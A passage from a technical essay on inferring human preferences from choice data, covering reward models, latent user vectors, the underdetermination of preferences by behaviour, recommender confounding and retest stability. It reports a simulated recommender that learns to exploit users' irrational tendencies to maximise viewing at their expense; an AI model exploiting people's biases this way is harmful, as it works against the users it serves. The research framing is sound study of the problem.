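PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but showed them different kinds of answers. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, and they differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, which differed more in content. An analyst who pooled the two datasets might find two clusters of people that differ only in which answers they saw.

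The features predict choices fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.672 on average, against 0.766 for a reward model without named features. Some participants in Community Alignment had also explained their choices, and a language model judged that 60.4 per cent of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features.

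But a feature that predicts choices can still mislead analysts about people's preferences. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75 per cent of participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that people rejected the subject because it was irrelevant to the prompts, so the result doesn't show that they didn't care about the environment. Context can also reverse a preference. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, a dataset of judgements about helpful and harmless answers.

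Movva and colleagues also measured how much individuals differ on each feature. They assumed that people's weights on each feature follow a single bell curve, and estimated its spread. In Community Alignment, people differed most over whether answers should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. The spread was 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the feature with the next-largest spread. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs.

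The model assumes a continuous range of tastes, so the 18 per cent who prefer paragraphs are not evidence of a distinct type. If that figure is the part of the bell curve beyond zero, many of them prefer paragraphs only slightly, and only about 3 per cent of all participants would like paragraphs at least as much as the average participant likes lists. Using 16 of each person's conversations to estimate her own weight on this one feature improved predictions by up to 1.1 per cent. The gain is small, but it shows that people can differ in a useful and measurable way without falling into groups.

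### A latent space compared with diagnoses

An earlier study, *Disentangled behavioral representations* (Dezfouli, Ashtiani and colleagues, 2019), compared vectors with information that didn't come from the behaviour record. It used data from 34 people with depression, 33 with bipolar disorder and 34 healthy volunteers. Each person played a game 12 times, choosing repeatedly between two actions that sometimes gave a reward. The encoder turned each game into a vector of two numbers, and the decoder turned the vector into the weights of a small neural network that predicted the player's next action.

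Dezfouli and colleagues first tried the method on 1,500 simulated players whose settings they knew. One of the vector's two numbers mainly varied with a player's tendency to repeat the last action, and the other mainly varied with how strongly rewards affected the player's choices. This clean match required an extra term in the training objective that encouraged the two numbers to have separate effects on behaviour. Another term pushed the distribution of vectors towards a single round bell curve, which discouraged separate clusters.

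Among the real players, vectors from the same person were closer together than vectors from different people. The second number in each vector, which mainly reflected whether a player tended to repeat an action or switch, differed between the healthy group and both the bipolar group (p < 0.001) and the depression group (p < 0.05). The first number, which mostly reflected sensitivity to reward, didn't differ between the groups.

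The vectors carried some information related to diagnosis, but the diagnoses did not form separate clusters. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that some bipolar patients behaved more like the average healthy or depressed player than like the average bipolar patient. This overlap is to be expected, because with groups of this size, an average difference of about 0.84 standard deviations is enough to reach p = 0.001. If two bell curves were that far apart, about a third of the people in one group would be closer to the other group's average. The actual difference may have been larger, but a small p-value alone is no reason to think the groups barely overlap.

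### Tests for a cluster

An analyst who wants to treat a cluster as a type of person should try at least five tests.

| Test | What the analyst does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Repeats the clustering on random subsets of people | The cluster depends on who happened to be in the data |
| Retraining | Trains the model again from a different starting point | The cluster depends on an accident of training |
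| No-cluster comparison | Applies the same procedure to simulated people whose tastes vary smoothly | The method produces such clusters by itself |
| New behaviour | Uses cluster membership to predict choices that the model hasn't seen | The cluster describes old choices but is no guide to new ones |
| Outside measure | Compares the clusters with information from another source, such as a questionnaire | The cluster may reflect topic, language or length of record |

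To test whether clusters survive resampling and retraining, the analyst should count how often two people who share a cluster in one run also share one in the next. Agreement can be high by chance, since two unrelated ways of dividing a population in half agree on about half of all pairs of people. Only agreement well above chance is evidence that the clusters are stable.

Clusters can pass these two tests even when there are no distinct types. With a single bell curve, k-means will put the dividing line near 0 in every large sample, so the clusters at −0.8 and +0.8 will keep coming back. The analyst therefore also needs the no-cluster comparison: two clusters account for 64 per cent of the variance of a single bell curve, so a real pair of types should account for clearly more. For example, equally common types centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, would account for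 about 92 per cent. The benchmark is different for longer vectors and short records, so the analyst should estimate it by simulating people's answers and putting them through the same encoder and clustering method.

Cluster labels can predict new behaviour well even when there are no types, so successful prediction doesn't by itself show that types exist. Suppose tastes for detail again follow the single bell curve, and the analyst knows only whether each person's $z$ is above or below 0. Predicting detail for the upper half and brevity for the lower half is right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a model that treats everyone alike. Knowing everyone's exact $z$ wouldn't raise the accuracy, because the best guess depends only on which side of 0 the person is.

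A better test uses a question that divides the members of a cluster. Suppose the chatbot offers the upper half a choice between a detailed answer and a very long one, with the same probabilities as in the earlier example. The cluster label gives the same prediction for all of them and is right about 59 per cent of the time, while predictions based on each person's exact $z$ are right about 73 per cent. If the cluster were a type whose members all had the same taste, the exact vector would not improve the predictions.

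Diagnoses can serve as an outside measure for real people, unlike built-in types. But Dezfouli and colleagues' results show why agreement with diagnosis on average is only weak support for types, because a smooth range of behaviour related to diagnosis would produce it too.

### Why the average need not fit a member

Even a cluster that passes every test describes its members only as a group. In the example with two halves, members of the upper half have an average 78 per cent chance of choosing the detailed answer. The chance is 55 per cent for a member with $z = 0.1$ and 98 per cent for one with $z = 2$. A chatbot that used the cluster average for both would be far too confident that the first would choose the detailed answer, and not confident enough that the second would.

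The more traits a cluster's members vary on, the fewer of them are typical on every trait. If members vary independently on ten traits, and "typical" means being in the middle third on each, only about one in 59,000 is typical on all ten. In a standard bell curve with 512 dimensions, nearly everyone is about 22.6 units from the centre, so hardly anyone has a vector close to the average.

Our viewer might share a real cluster with people who watch crashes, stunts and horror films. If 80 per cent of the members like horror, it is reasonable to guess at first that a member with no other history does too. But that figure is weak evidence about our viewer if she has skipped every horror film the platform has offered her. The cluster average also doesn't show whether she regrets the crash videos that put her there, as some other members do.

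## Separating preference from belief, bias and circumstance

Suppose a canteen offers a woman chocolate or fruit every afternoon, and she takes chocolate 80 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between her rewards is the log-odds of her choice, $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, which is 1.39 in favour of chocolate. At least three explanations fit this record:

- Taste: she prefers chocolate by 1.39.
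- Impulse: she prefers fruit by 1, but the sight of chocolate sets off an impulse worth 2.39.
- Belief: she prefers fresh fruit to chocolate by 1 and chocolate to spoiled fruit by 4, and she thinks there is a 48 per cent chance that the fruit is spoiled.

A user vector that predicts the 80 per cent is compatible with all three explanations, but each calls for a different action from a system acting on her behalf. The system should offer her chocolate if she prefers it, keep it out of sight if she takes it on impulse, or tell her that the fruit is fresh if she thinks it isn't. The explanations also predict different behaviour if the canteen changes something. The table gives her chance of taking chocolate, assuming that ordering a day ahead removes the impulse.

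| Setting | Taste | Impulse | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary afternoon | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Someone shows her that the fruit is fresh | 80% | 80% | 27% |
| She orders a day ahead | 80% | 27% | 80% |

The canteen's record covers only ordinary afternoons, so a longer record would measure the 80 per cent more precisely without favouring any of the explanations. The explanations imply different rewards, and under two of them she prefers (fresh) fruit. Rotating a latent space, by contrast, changes the coordinates but not the rewards.

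### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem remains even for an observer who knows how she would behave in every possible setting. They call this complete description of her behaviour her policy, $\pi$. Her reward function $R$ scores each action in each situation. Between the two is her *planner*, $p$, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, including any biases and false beliefs. Her behaviour is then

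$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer knows $\pi$ and wants $R$, but doesn't know $p$ either. Any reward function at all will fit, because the observer can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann call their own proof trivial. They then describe three pairs that always fit, whatever the person does:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for the woman |
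|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and produces her actual behaviour | 0 for everything | She has no preferences |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, mistakes included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly anti-rational and hates everything she does |

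The reversal in the last row works for any planner $p$ and reward function $R$. Let $-p$ be the planner that responds to each reward function as $p$ responds to its negative, so that $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives the same behaviour as $p$ applied to $R$. If the impulse explanation fits her behaviour, another explanation fits equally well, in which she prefers chocolate but her planner acts as if her preferences were reversed.

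Asking her wouldn't show which explanation is right, because answering a question is also behaviour. If she says "I wish I had taken the fruit", the anti-rational explanation still fits if we assume that she says the opposite of what she wants.

A system that acts on the preferences it infers for a person could serve that person very badly. An earlier theorem, which Armstrong and Mindermann cite, shows that whatever the system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss. The system can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

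### Why the simplest explanation needn't be right

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The anti-rational explanation looks contrived, so one might expect a preference for simplicity to remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Their argument has three steps:

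1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can produce her policy by applying the planner to the reward function. That takes one short instruction, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has her policy can build each of the three pairs in the table with a few more lines of code.
3. The three pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

Reversing a pair also takes very little code, so the right reward function and its negative are about equally complex.

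The argument depends on the programming language. A language designed for the purpose could use a single symbol for the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the basic operations are short. Most ordinary languages would qualify.

They do not prove that the right pair is more complex than the three in the table, but they give good reasons to expect it. The right planner has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include that difference and thousands like it. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. The right pair therefore needs information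 about how to judge a choice, and her policy doesn't contain it.

The result about reversed pairs doesn't depend on this unproven claim, but it has a different weakness. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so an explanation that needs ten more bits is about a thousand times less likely. A pair and its reverse could therefore be "about equally complex" while the odds still strongly favour the right sign. This objection is weaker against the three pairs in the table if the right pair really does need a long list of biases.

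People judge one another's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a small number of them, together with enough data, would let a system infer the rest.

### Preference and bias in a VAE

VPL already contains a planner, the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that a person picks what she prefers, apart from random slips. VPL must therefore attribute anything systematic in her choices to the reward. For the woman in the canteen, that would include the whole 1.39, whether it came from taste, impulse or belief.

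A modeller could try to separate them by giving the decoder two outputs, $r$ for how much she prefers chocolate to fruit and $b$ for the pull of any bias towards chocolate:

$$P(\text{chocolate}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r + b)}}$$

The prediction depends only on the sum of preference and bias, so the prior determines how that sum is divided between them. Suppose preference $r$ and bias $b$ are two numbers in her user vector, each with the standard prior, and she has taken chocolate on 80 afternoons out of 100. The most probable value of each is about 0.67. If the modeller instead gives $b$ a prior standard deviation of 2, the most probable values become about 0.27 for $r$ and 1.10 for $b$. The predictions are almost the same, and the woman's actual preference and bias are the same in both cases.

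With equal priors, Bayes' rule would at least leave $r$ very uncertain, with a spread of about 0.72 and roughly a one in six chance that she prefers fruit. Observing more afternoons would hardly reduce that spread. A standard encoder would understate this uncertainty, because it can't represent that a higher $r$ would require a lower $b$. Its best approximation has a spread of about 0.24 for both $r$ and $b$, which makes the chance that she prefers fruit look like 0.3 per cent.

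A model output labelled "preference" may not represent what a person prefers. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, by Steinhardt, makes this point about models of consumers that include a hidden variable called the utility function. Training adjusts this variable to predict purchases. Whether it matches what a consumer values depends on whether the rest of the model describes her correctly, and a model that describes her incorrectly can still predict purchases well.

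### Choices depend on what people are offered

In Steinhardt's example, people like cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. A model might attribute their choices to something else that varies with temperature. Its estimates of everyone's tastes might also become less certain, or it might move the rewards for hot and cold drinks closer together so that random errors can explain the variation. In each case, the model would misdescribe what people like because it leaves out the effect of temperature.

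Clicks in a recommender system depend on what the platform makes easy to click as well as on what people like. Suppose a platform shows a viewer 90 crash videos and 10 woodworking videos, and he clicks half of each kind. His record will contain 45 clicks on crashes and 5 on woodworking. A model that receives only the clicks would infer a strong taste for crashes.

If the platform kept a log of what it showed him, we can easily correct his clicks by dividing the number for each kind of video by the share of the time that kind appeared, which gives 45/0.9 = 50 and 5/0.1 = 50. But if the platform never showed him a woodworking video, no correction would let us work out whether he would have clicked it.

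The distortion can grow when a platform trains its recommender on clicks that earlier recommendations produced. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, every user picked one item based on its appeal to them and its rank in their list. In their formula, an item in tenth place had to appeal about 6.3 times as much as the top item to be chosen over it.

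In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users' choices became slightly more alike for a while when the recommender was trained only once, but this effect faded. When the recommender was retrained at every step, choices became more alike than they would have been under ideal recommendations, without a matching gain in how much users got out of the items. This happened with all four realistic recommenders tested. Since users' tastes were fixed, the extra similarity came entirely from the recommendations, and user vectors based on those choices would make people's tastes look more alike than they were.

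These simulations use simplified users, so they don't show how large the effect is on a real platform, but they give a reason to be careful with standard accuracy tests. Chaney and colleagues point out that MovieLens, a source of data for Liang and colleagues' VAE, recommends films to its users by collaborative filtering. A model that predicts those users' missing ratings well may partly be predicting what MovieLens recommended. In preliminary runs, correcting for exposure made users' choices less alike and increased how much they benefited from the items. Chaney and colleagues advise platforms at least to record which recommendations were in place when people made their choices.

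### Features that go together

Even when a platform records everything it offers, some features may nearly always appear together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested how this affects reward models with UltraFeedback, the collection of scored chatbot answers that Poddar and colleagues also used. They labelled the better answer in each pair by a rule that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. Then they trained reward models on sets of pairs in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees. The table shows the percentage of choices the models predicted correctly.

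| Correlation in training | New answers with the same correlation | New answers with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 |

Testing only on answers like the training data would reveal almost no problem. On answers where the usual correlation between obedience and truthfulness was reversed, accuracy fell by up to 10 points. About half of that drop also occurred when the training data had no such correlation, so the correlation explains only the rest. In the full UltraFeedback collection the correlation is 0.63, so a model trained on it could easily represent a user's preference for obedient answers as a preference for truthful ones.

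A person's goals can also affect which choices she faces. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask a chatbot specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A model trained on their choices might learn to rate jargon highly in general, or for anyone who asks a medical question.

One experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some people judged how helpful answers to ordinary requests were, while others judged how harmless answers to provocative prompts were. The experiment used a version with artificial labels, which made it possible to test what each group would prefer on the other group's prompts. When the user's goal always matched the type of prompt in training, all three models scored below 55 per cent on mismatched cases, barely better than guessing. Adding mismatched cases to the training data helped, as did a network designed to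 keep information about the user's goal out of its summary of each answer.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave their models each user's goal. A VAE has to infer the goal from the user's record, where it is already correlated with the type of prompt. If people who care about harmlessness write provocative prompts, the encoder can identify them from the prompts alone, and $z$ may encode what they write about instead of what they prefer.

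Random assignment breaks such links. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the gold standard as giving a representative group of people randomly chosen prompts and answers. Where that isn't possible, some researchers look for an *instrumental variable*, something that affects which items a person encounters but affects her feedback only through those items. *Mitigating Dual Latent Confounding Biases in Recommender Systems* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses user features, such as gender, as instruments and combines them with the kind of VAE that Khemakhem and colleagues developed. Its proof that these features qualify assumes a causal diagram in which they have no direct effect on feedback. This is the method's main assumption, and it is hard to believe for many products. It is false, for example, if men and women who watch the same film tend to rate it differently.

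A randomised experiment is much stronger evidence than observational data because it removes the influence of circumstance. But it measures what makes people choose something, which can be bias rather than preference. For example, if a platform put lurid thumbnails on randomly chosen videos and clicks rose, the experiment would show that the thumbnails caused the increase. A reward model could predict that effect perfectly and still misclassify it as preference.

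### Changing the setting and asking about beliefs

Steinhardt suggests judging a hidden variable by whether it leads to good predictions in many different settings, including untried ones. This is a much harder test than predicting more of the same data. If the belief explanation was right in the canteen example, a model that attributed everything to taste would fail the test once someone showed the woman that the fruit was fresh. On a video platform, moving videos around the screen at random would show whether a viewer liked crash videos or just clicked the top left corner.

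Steinhardt also says that if a feature of someone's utility function would affect her actions in some possible setting, a model that passes the test must get that feature right. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, in which an observer can predict her actions in every setting and still not know her reward function. Steinhardt's claim needs a further assumption about how utility leads to action. Suppose the woman takes chocolate 80 per cent of the time on the spot but orders it only 27 per cent of the time a day ahead. The change shows that seeing the chocolate affects her choice, but someone still has to decide whether ordering ahead removes an impulse that distorts her choice, or whether she forgets a day ahead how much she enjoys chocolate.

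Varied settings are still useful, because explanations differ in practice mostly over what would happen if something changed. Unlike the 80 per cent figure alone, evidence that she chooses differently in advance gives a system a reason to ask her which choice it should follow.

Beliefs are a particular problem because nobody observes them directly, as Steinhardt and Evans point out in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. In one of their examples, a person walks to a cafe that has already closed. A model that assumes she knew it was closed might infer that she wanted a walk. In another, a person takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation suggests a different preference.

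Asking people what they believe removes one unknown, if they answer accurately. In the canteen, if the woman is sure that the fruit is fresh, the belief explanation is wrong. But if she says there is a 48 per cent chance that it is spoiled, her choices still don't show whether she prefers fresh fruit to chocolate. They fit the original story, in which she values fresh fruit at 1 above chocolate and spoiled fruit at 4 below it, but they also fit one in which she values fresh fruit at 1 below chocolate and spoiled fruit at about 1.8 below it. Showing her that the fruit is fresh would distinguish the two, since she would then take chocolate 27 per cent of the time in the first case and 73 per cent in the second.

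### Building in a model of bias

A more ambitious approach is to model people's biases explicitly and account for them when inferring preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It represents temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1 + kd)$ of its full value.

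Suppose $k$ is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 to someone, and a meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth 10. From her starting point, the doughnut is four steps away and the cafe is six. The doughnut counts for 6/5 = 1.2 and the meal for 10/7 = 1.4, so she sets out for the cafe. Her route passes the doughnut shop. At the door, the doughnut counts for its full 6 and the meal, still two steps away, counts for 10/3 = 3.3, so she goes in.

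A person who foresees this may take a longer route to avoid the shop. The detour is valuable evidence because someone who just liked doughnuts best would have no reason to take it. A model that allows only for random mistakes has to treat the detour as a random mistake.

Evans and colleagues consider a range of possible people who differ in their preferences, beliefs, randomness and discounting, and use Bayes' rule to find which of them would have taken the observed routes. In one test, someone ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the detour to the cafe once. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe, whereas under a model without temptation, the person appeared to prefer doughnuts. Of 50 people shown the same routes, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points.

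Both figures are close to even, so the model did not identify the person's hidden preference with confidence. The result does show that the option someone chooses most often can differ from the one most likely to be their favourite. Agreement with human judges is also limited evidence, because the judges may share the modellers' assumptions about temptation. Evans and colleagues want better standards than human judgement, and tests in more realistic settings than a small grid of streets and restaurants.

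Even a good model of bias can leave several explanations open. A person might take a longer route that avoids a doughnut shop and passes a closed noodle shop. She may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The model assigns a probability to each explanation. For a system that has to act on her behalf, these probabilities are better than one confident answer because they show when it should ask her what she wants.

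### What a wrong model of bias costs

In the canteen, any error in the assumed bias causes an equal error in the inferred preference. If the modeller assumes that the sight of chocolate adds an impulse worth $b$, the woman's inferred preference for chocolate is $1.39 - b$. If she has no such impulse and simply loves chocolate, assuming one above 1.39 reverses her inferred ranking. A modeller who assumes an impulse of 2.39, for example, will conclude that she prefers fruit by 1.

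Assuming that there is no bias can be just as harmful. Steinhardt and Evans modelled Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. Working reduces her utility by 1, and finishing gives her a reward that shrinks slightly with each day of delay. If Alice were rational, she would either finish on the first day or never start, but she waits until the last. After six days of waiting, a model that assumes rational choice with random slips assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. An assistant that relied on this model might cancel the paper at that point. When Alice finally finishes, the model's estimate returns roughly to where it started, because the model now attributes all her behaviour to randomness. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task.

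A model may predict behaviour accurately and still be wrong about a person's preferences. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes her goal could predict all 100, but if small errors elsewhere in it lead to two wrong predictions, it will score lower than the first model. A modeller choosing by accuracy would then pick the model that is wrong about what she values.

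Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the right model should also be better at predicting details, such as which tasks a person does first. They find it reasonable, but note that researchers once expected language models with explicit grammar to predict the next word better than simpler models, and the simpler models did better. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* argues more generally that none of the standard formulas linking preferences to behaviour is accurate for humans, so applying them to real data may produce systematic errors.

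### Labelling preferences and biases

Gorman and Armstrong (2022) conclude in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that nobody can learn a person's values from unlabelled behaviour alone, and that some of the data must have labels that record a normative assumption. One of their examples is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. Another is a rule for settling conflicts, such as giving moral values priority over tastes.

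They illustrate the problem with a simulated video recommender. Each video has five features related to people's preferences, such as its storyline, and five that exploit their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance that a user watches a video to the end is

$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between the video's tricks and the ones that work on this user. The formula treats the two distances in exactly the same way. Swapping the names of the two sets of features would leave every probability unchanged, so only the labels show which set is which.

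A recommender that knew everything about its users and tried to maximise viewing got them to finish 77 per cent of its videos, but left them worse off, with an average reward of −2.4. Users watched only 46 per cent of the videos from a recommender that always chose the one closest to their preferences, but their average reward was about +3. The negative figure depends on how much Gorman and Armstrong assumed users would gain by doing something else, but whatever that amount, viewing and benefit conflict whenever the video that best exploits a user isn't the one that suits her best.

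The short post *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) argues that AIs should learn preferences labelled as preferences but shouldn't learn biases, even if they are labelled as biases, because a system that knows people's biases can exploit them. This counts against Evans and colleagues' approach only if the system has the wrong goal. In the simulation, a recommender that started out knowing only the users' preferences, correctly labelled, still served them worse over time, because it was trying to maximise viewing and gradually learned which tricks worked. A system that aims to serve its users but has only their clicks as evidence needs some account of their biases to infer their preferences.

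A VAE could use labels by treating some choices as free of bias. Suppose the canteen lets the woman order a day ahead, after showing her that the fruit is fresh, and the modeller sets $b$ to 0 for those orders. If she orders chocolate 27 per cent of the time, the model will infer that she prefers fruit by 1. If she also knows on ordinary afternoons that the fruit is fresh, the model can attribute the difference of 2.39 between her advance orders and her ordinary choices to an impulse. The prior no longer determines how the 1.39 is divided, but the result now depends on the modeller's judgement that advance orders show her real preference. If she orders fruit only because her colleagues can read the order form, the model will infer a preference for fruit that she doesn't have and treat her preference for chocolate as a bias.

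## Whether the recovered preferences are stable

If the modeller is right to trust the woman's advance orders, they show what she preferred on the days she placed them. Suppose she ordered chocolate last week and fruit this week. She may have ticked the wrong box (noise), she may want fruit whenever the weather is warm (dependence on the situation), or she may have lost her taste for chocolate (real change). A system acting for her should ignore a mistake, check the forecast if her choice depends on the weather, and revise its estimate if her taste has changed. Premise 5 holds only if the user vector encodes something that persists, so the modeller has to tell these causes apart.

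### What a retest can show

The obvious test is to ask a person the same question twice. Suppose her preference is fixed and each answer matches it with probability 0.9. Her two answers agree when both match or both miss:

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

Suppose a person always prefers the same one of two options but picks the other by mistake, at random, 10 per cent of the time. If she is asked twice, her answers will contradict each other 18 per cent of the time, although her preference never changes. A model that recovered her preference perfectly would still predict only 90 per cent of her answers, because the slips are unpredictable. This is higher than the 82 per cent rate at which her own answers agree, because a slip in either answer can make them differ, while the model's prediction contains no slips.

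The same agreement can go with a lower ceiling. Another person might be certain about 64 per cent of the questions and toss a coin on the rest. She also agrees with herself 82 per cent of the time, but no model can predict more than 82 per cent of her answers. In general, for two-way questions and an agreement rate $a$, the ceiling lies between $a$ and

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

provided that her preferences don't change between the sessions and she doesn't remember her first answers.

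Two sessions aren't enough to distinguish noisy answers from a change in preference. In the table, one person has a fixed preference, and each answer has an 88 per cent chance of matching it. The other person's preference has a 5 per cent chance of reversing each month, and each of her answers has a 90 per cent chance of matching her preference at the time.

| Gap between sessions | Agreement with noise only | Agreement with noise and change |
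|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 79% | 79% |
| 6 months | 79% | 67% |
| 12 months | 79% | 59% |

A researcher who retests people only once, after a month, cannot tell whether a difference in their recovered preferences comes from measurement noise or from a real change in what they prefer. Several sessions at different intervals can separate the two, because noise lowers the agreement between sessions equally at every interval, while real change lowers it more as the interval grows.

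Changes in situation can look like noise too. Suppose a viewer picks crash videos over woodworking 90 per cent of the time at night, but picks woodworking 90 per cent of the time in her workshop. Her choices on two different nights agree 82 per cent of the time, but a night and a workshop session agree only 18 per cent of the time. If half of the sessions take place in each setting, the overall agreement is 50 per cent however far apart the sessions are, exactly as if she were tossing a coin. Only a record of where and when she chose would show how predictable she is. With moods that last for days or weeks, agreement instead falls as the gap between sessions grows, then levels off once the gap is longer than the mood.

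### Retests of people's answers

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compares how well a model predicts people's survey answers with how consistently people repeat them. In the study, 1,052 US adults talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and then answered surveys. A language model predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, without seeing that person's answers to the questions being scored. When the participants answered again two weeks later, 79.5 per cent of their answers were the same. Simulations based on the interview and the other survey answers matched 72.8 per cent of the original answers, and a model that had also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions matched 75.2 per cent.

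Researchers sometimes express such results as a share of people's own consistency. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites an earlier result for interview-based simulations this way, as 85 per cent. By the same measure, 72.8 out of 79.5 is 92 per cent. That is less impressive than it sounds, because naming the most common answer to every question, with no information about the individual, was right 59.3 per cent of the time in Park and colleagues' sample, or 75 per cent by this measure. Participants' consistency also isn't the upper limit, because if their answers varied only through noise, the best possible predictor would score between 79.5 and about 89 per cent.

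For judgements of chatbot answers, the evidence is thinner. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, had ten participants judge the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If the rest were all switches to the other answer, caused only by noise, even the best possible model could predict no more than 68 to 80 per cent of such choices. Participants could also say "about the same", however, so some may not have switched to the other answer. The accuracies of 55 to 69 per cent that reward models reached on real users look less poor against that limit, although those users were judging different material.

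Participants repeated 34 of the 46 choices (73.9 per cent) that they had first called "much better" and 17 of the 29 (58.6 per cent) that they had called "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the stronger judgements, which was a reasonable way to get cleaner data. But with so few choices, a difference this size could easily arise by chance.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found a related inconsistency without a retest. The researchers searched PRISM and another dataset for pairs of similar prompts and answers that the same person had scored. The typical participant routinely gave such pairs scores 15 or more points apart, so a few careless people can't account for the gaps. However, texts that a program counts as similar may differ in a detail that matters to the participant, such as a factual error, so some of these gaps may reflect consistent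 preferences.

The best evidence for separating noise from real change comes from people who returned several times. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions of moral scenarios about patients. Their answers were less stable when a scenario involved more trade-offs between the patients' features. Models of the same participant's preferences from different sessions also agreed less as the gap between the sessions grew. Constant noise would not produce that decline, which suggests that some preferences changed. But participants may also have become bored and answered less carefully in later sessions, and two sessions far apart are more likely to include a late one. Comparing two late sessions would help to rule that out.

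Broad statements seem to last much longer than single choices. *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed 530 people about 22 months after they had written instructions for an ideal chatbot. When shown their old instructions, 92 per cent agreed that these still represented their preferences. This is weaker evidence than a blind retest, because people may accept a description simply from believing they wrote it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, cite a study in which experimenters secretly altered participants' recorded views, and many participants then changed their views to match the false record.

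### Games and self-descriptions

Psychologists have studied the stability of one preference, the willingness to take risks, in far more detail. For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking in a single day. Some measures asked people how willing they were to take risks. Others asked how often they smoked, gambled or did other risky things. A third set were games and lotteries, most played for real money. Six months later, 109 participants repeated all the measures.

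| Measure | Average correlation between the two sessions |
|---|---|
| Self-described willingness to take risks | 0.68 |
| Reported frequency of risky activities | 0.65 |
| Choices in games and lotteries | 0.46 |
| General factor computed from all the measures | 0.85 |

The general factor, a latent variable that summarises what the measures have in common, was more stable than nearly all of them. This supports the view that a lasting disposition can underlie unreliable answers. But the factor explained little or none of the variation in the game results, which hardly correlated with self-descriptions (0.06 on average) or with one another (0.08). A model trained only on choices in one such game could therefore miss the stable disposition.

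Averaging several measures doesn't by itself make the result stable. Frey and colleagues also found a narrower factor shared by several of the lotteries, and it was not much more stable than people's responses to the individual lotteries. If those responses depend on how people feel that day, combining several lotteries from the same day won't remove the effect.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. They used a model that separates random error from gradual change. One way to write it is

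$$r(t) = R\,\big[(1 - c) + c\,s^{t}\big]$$

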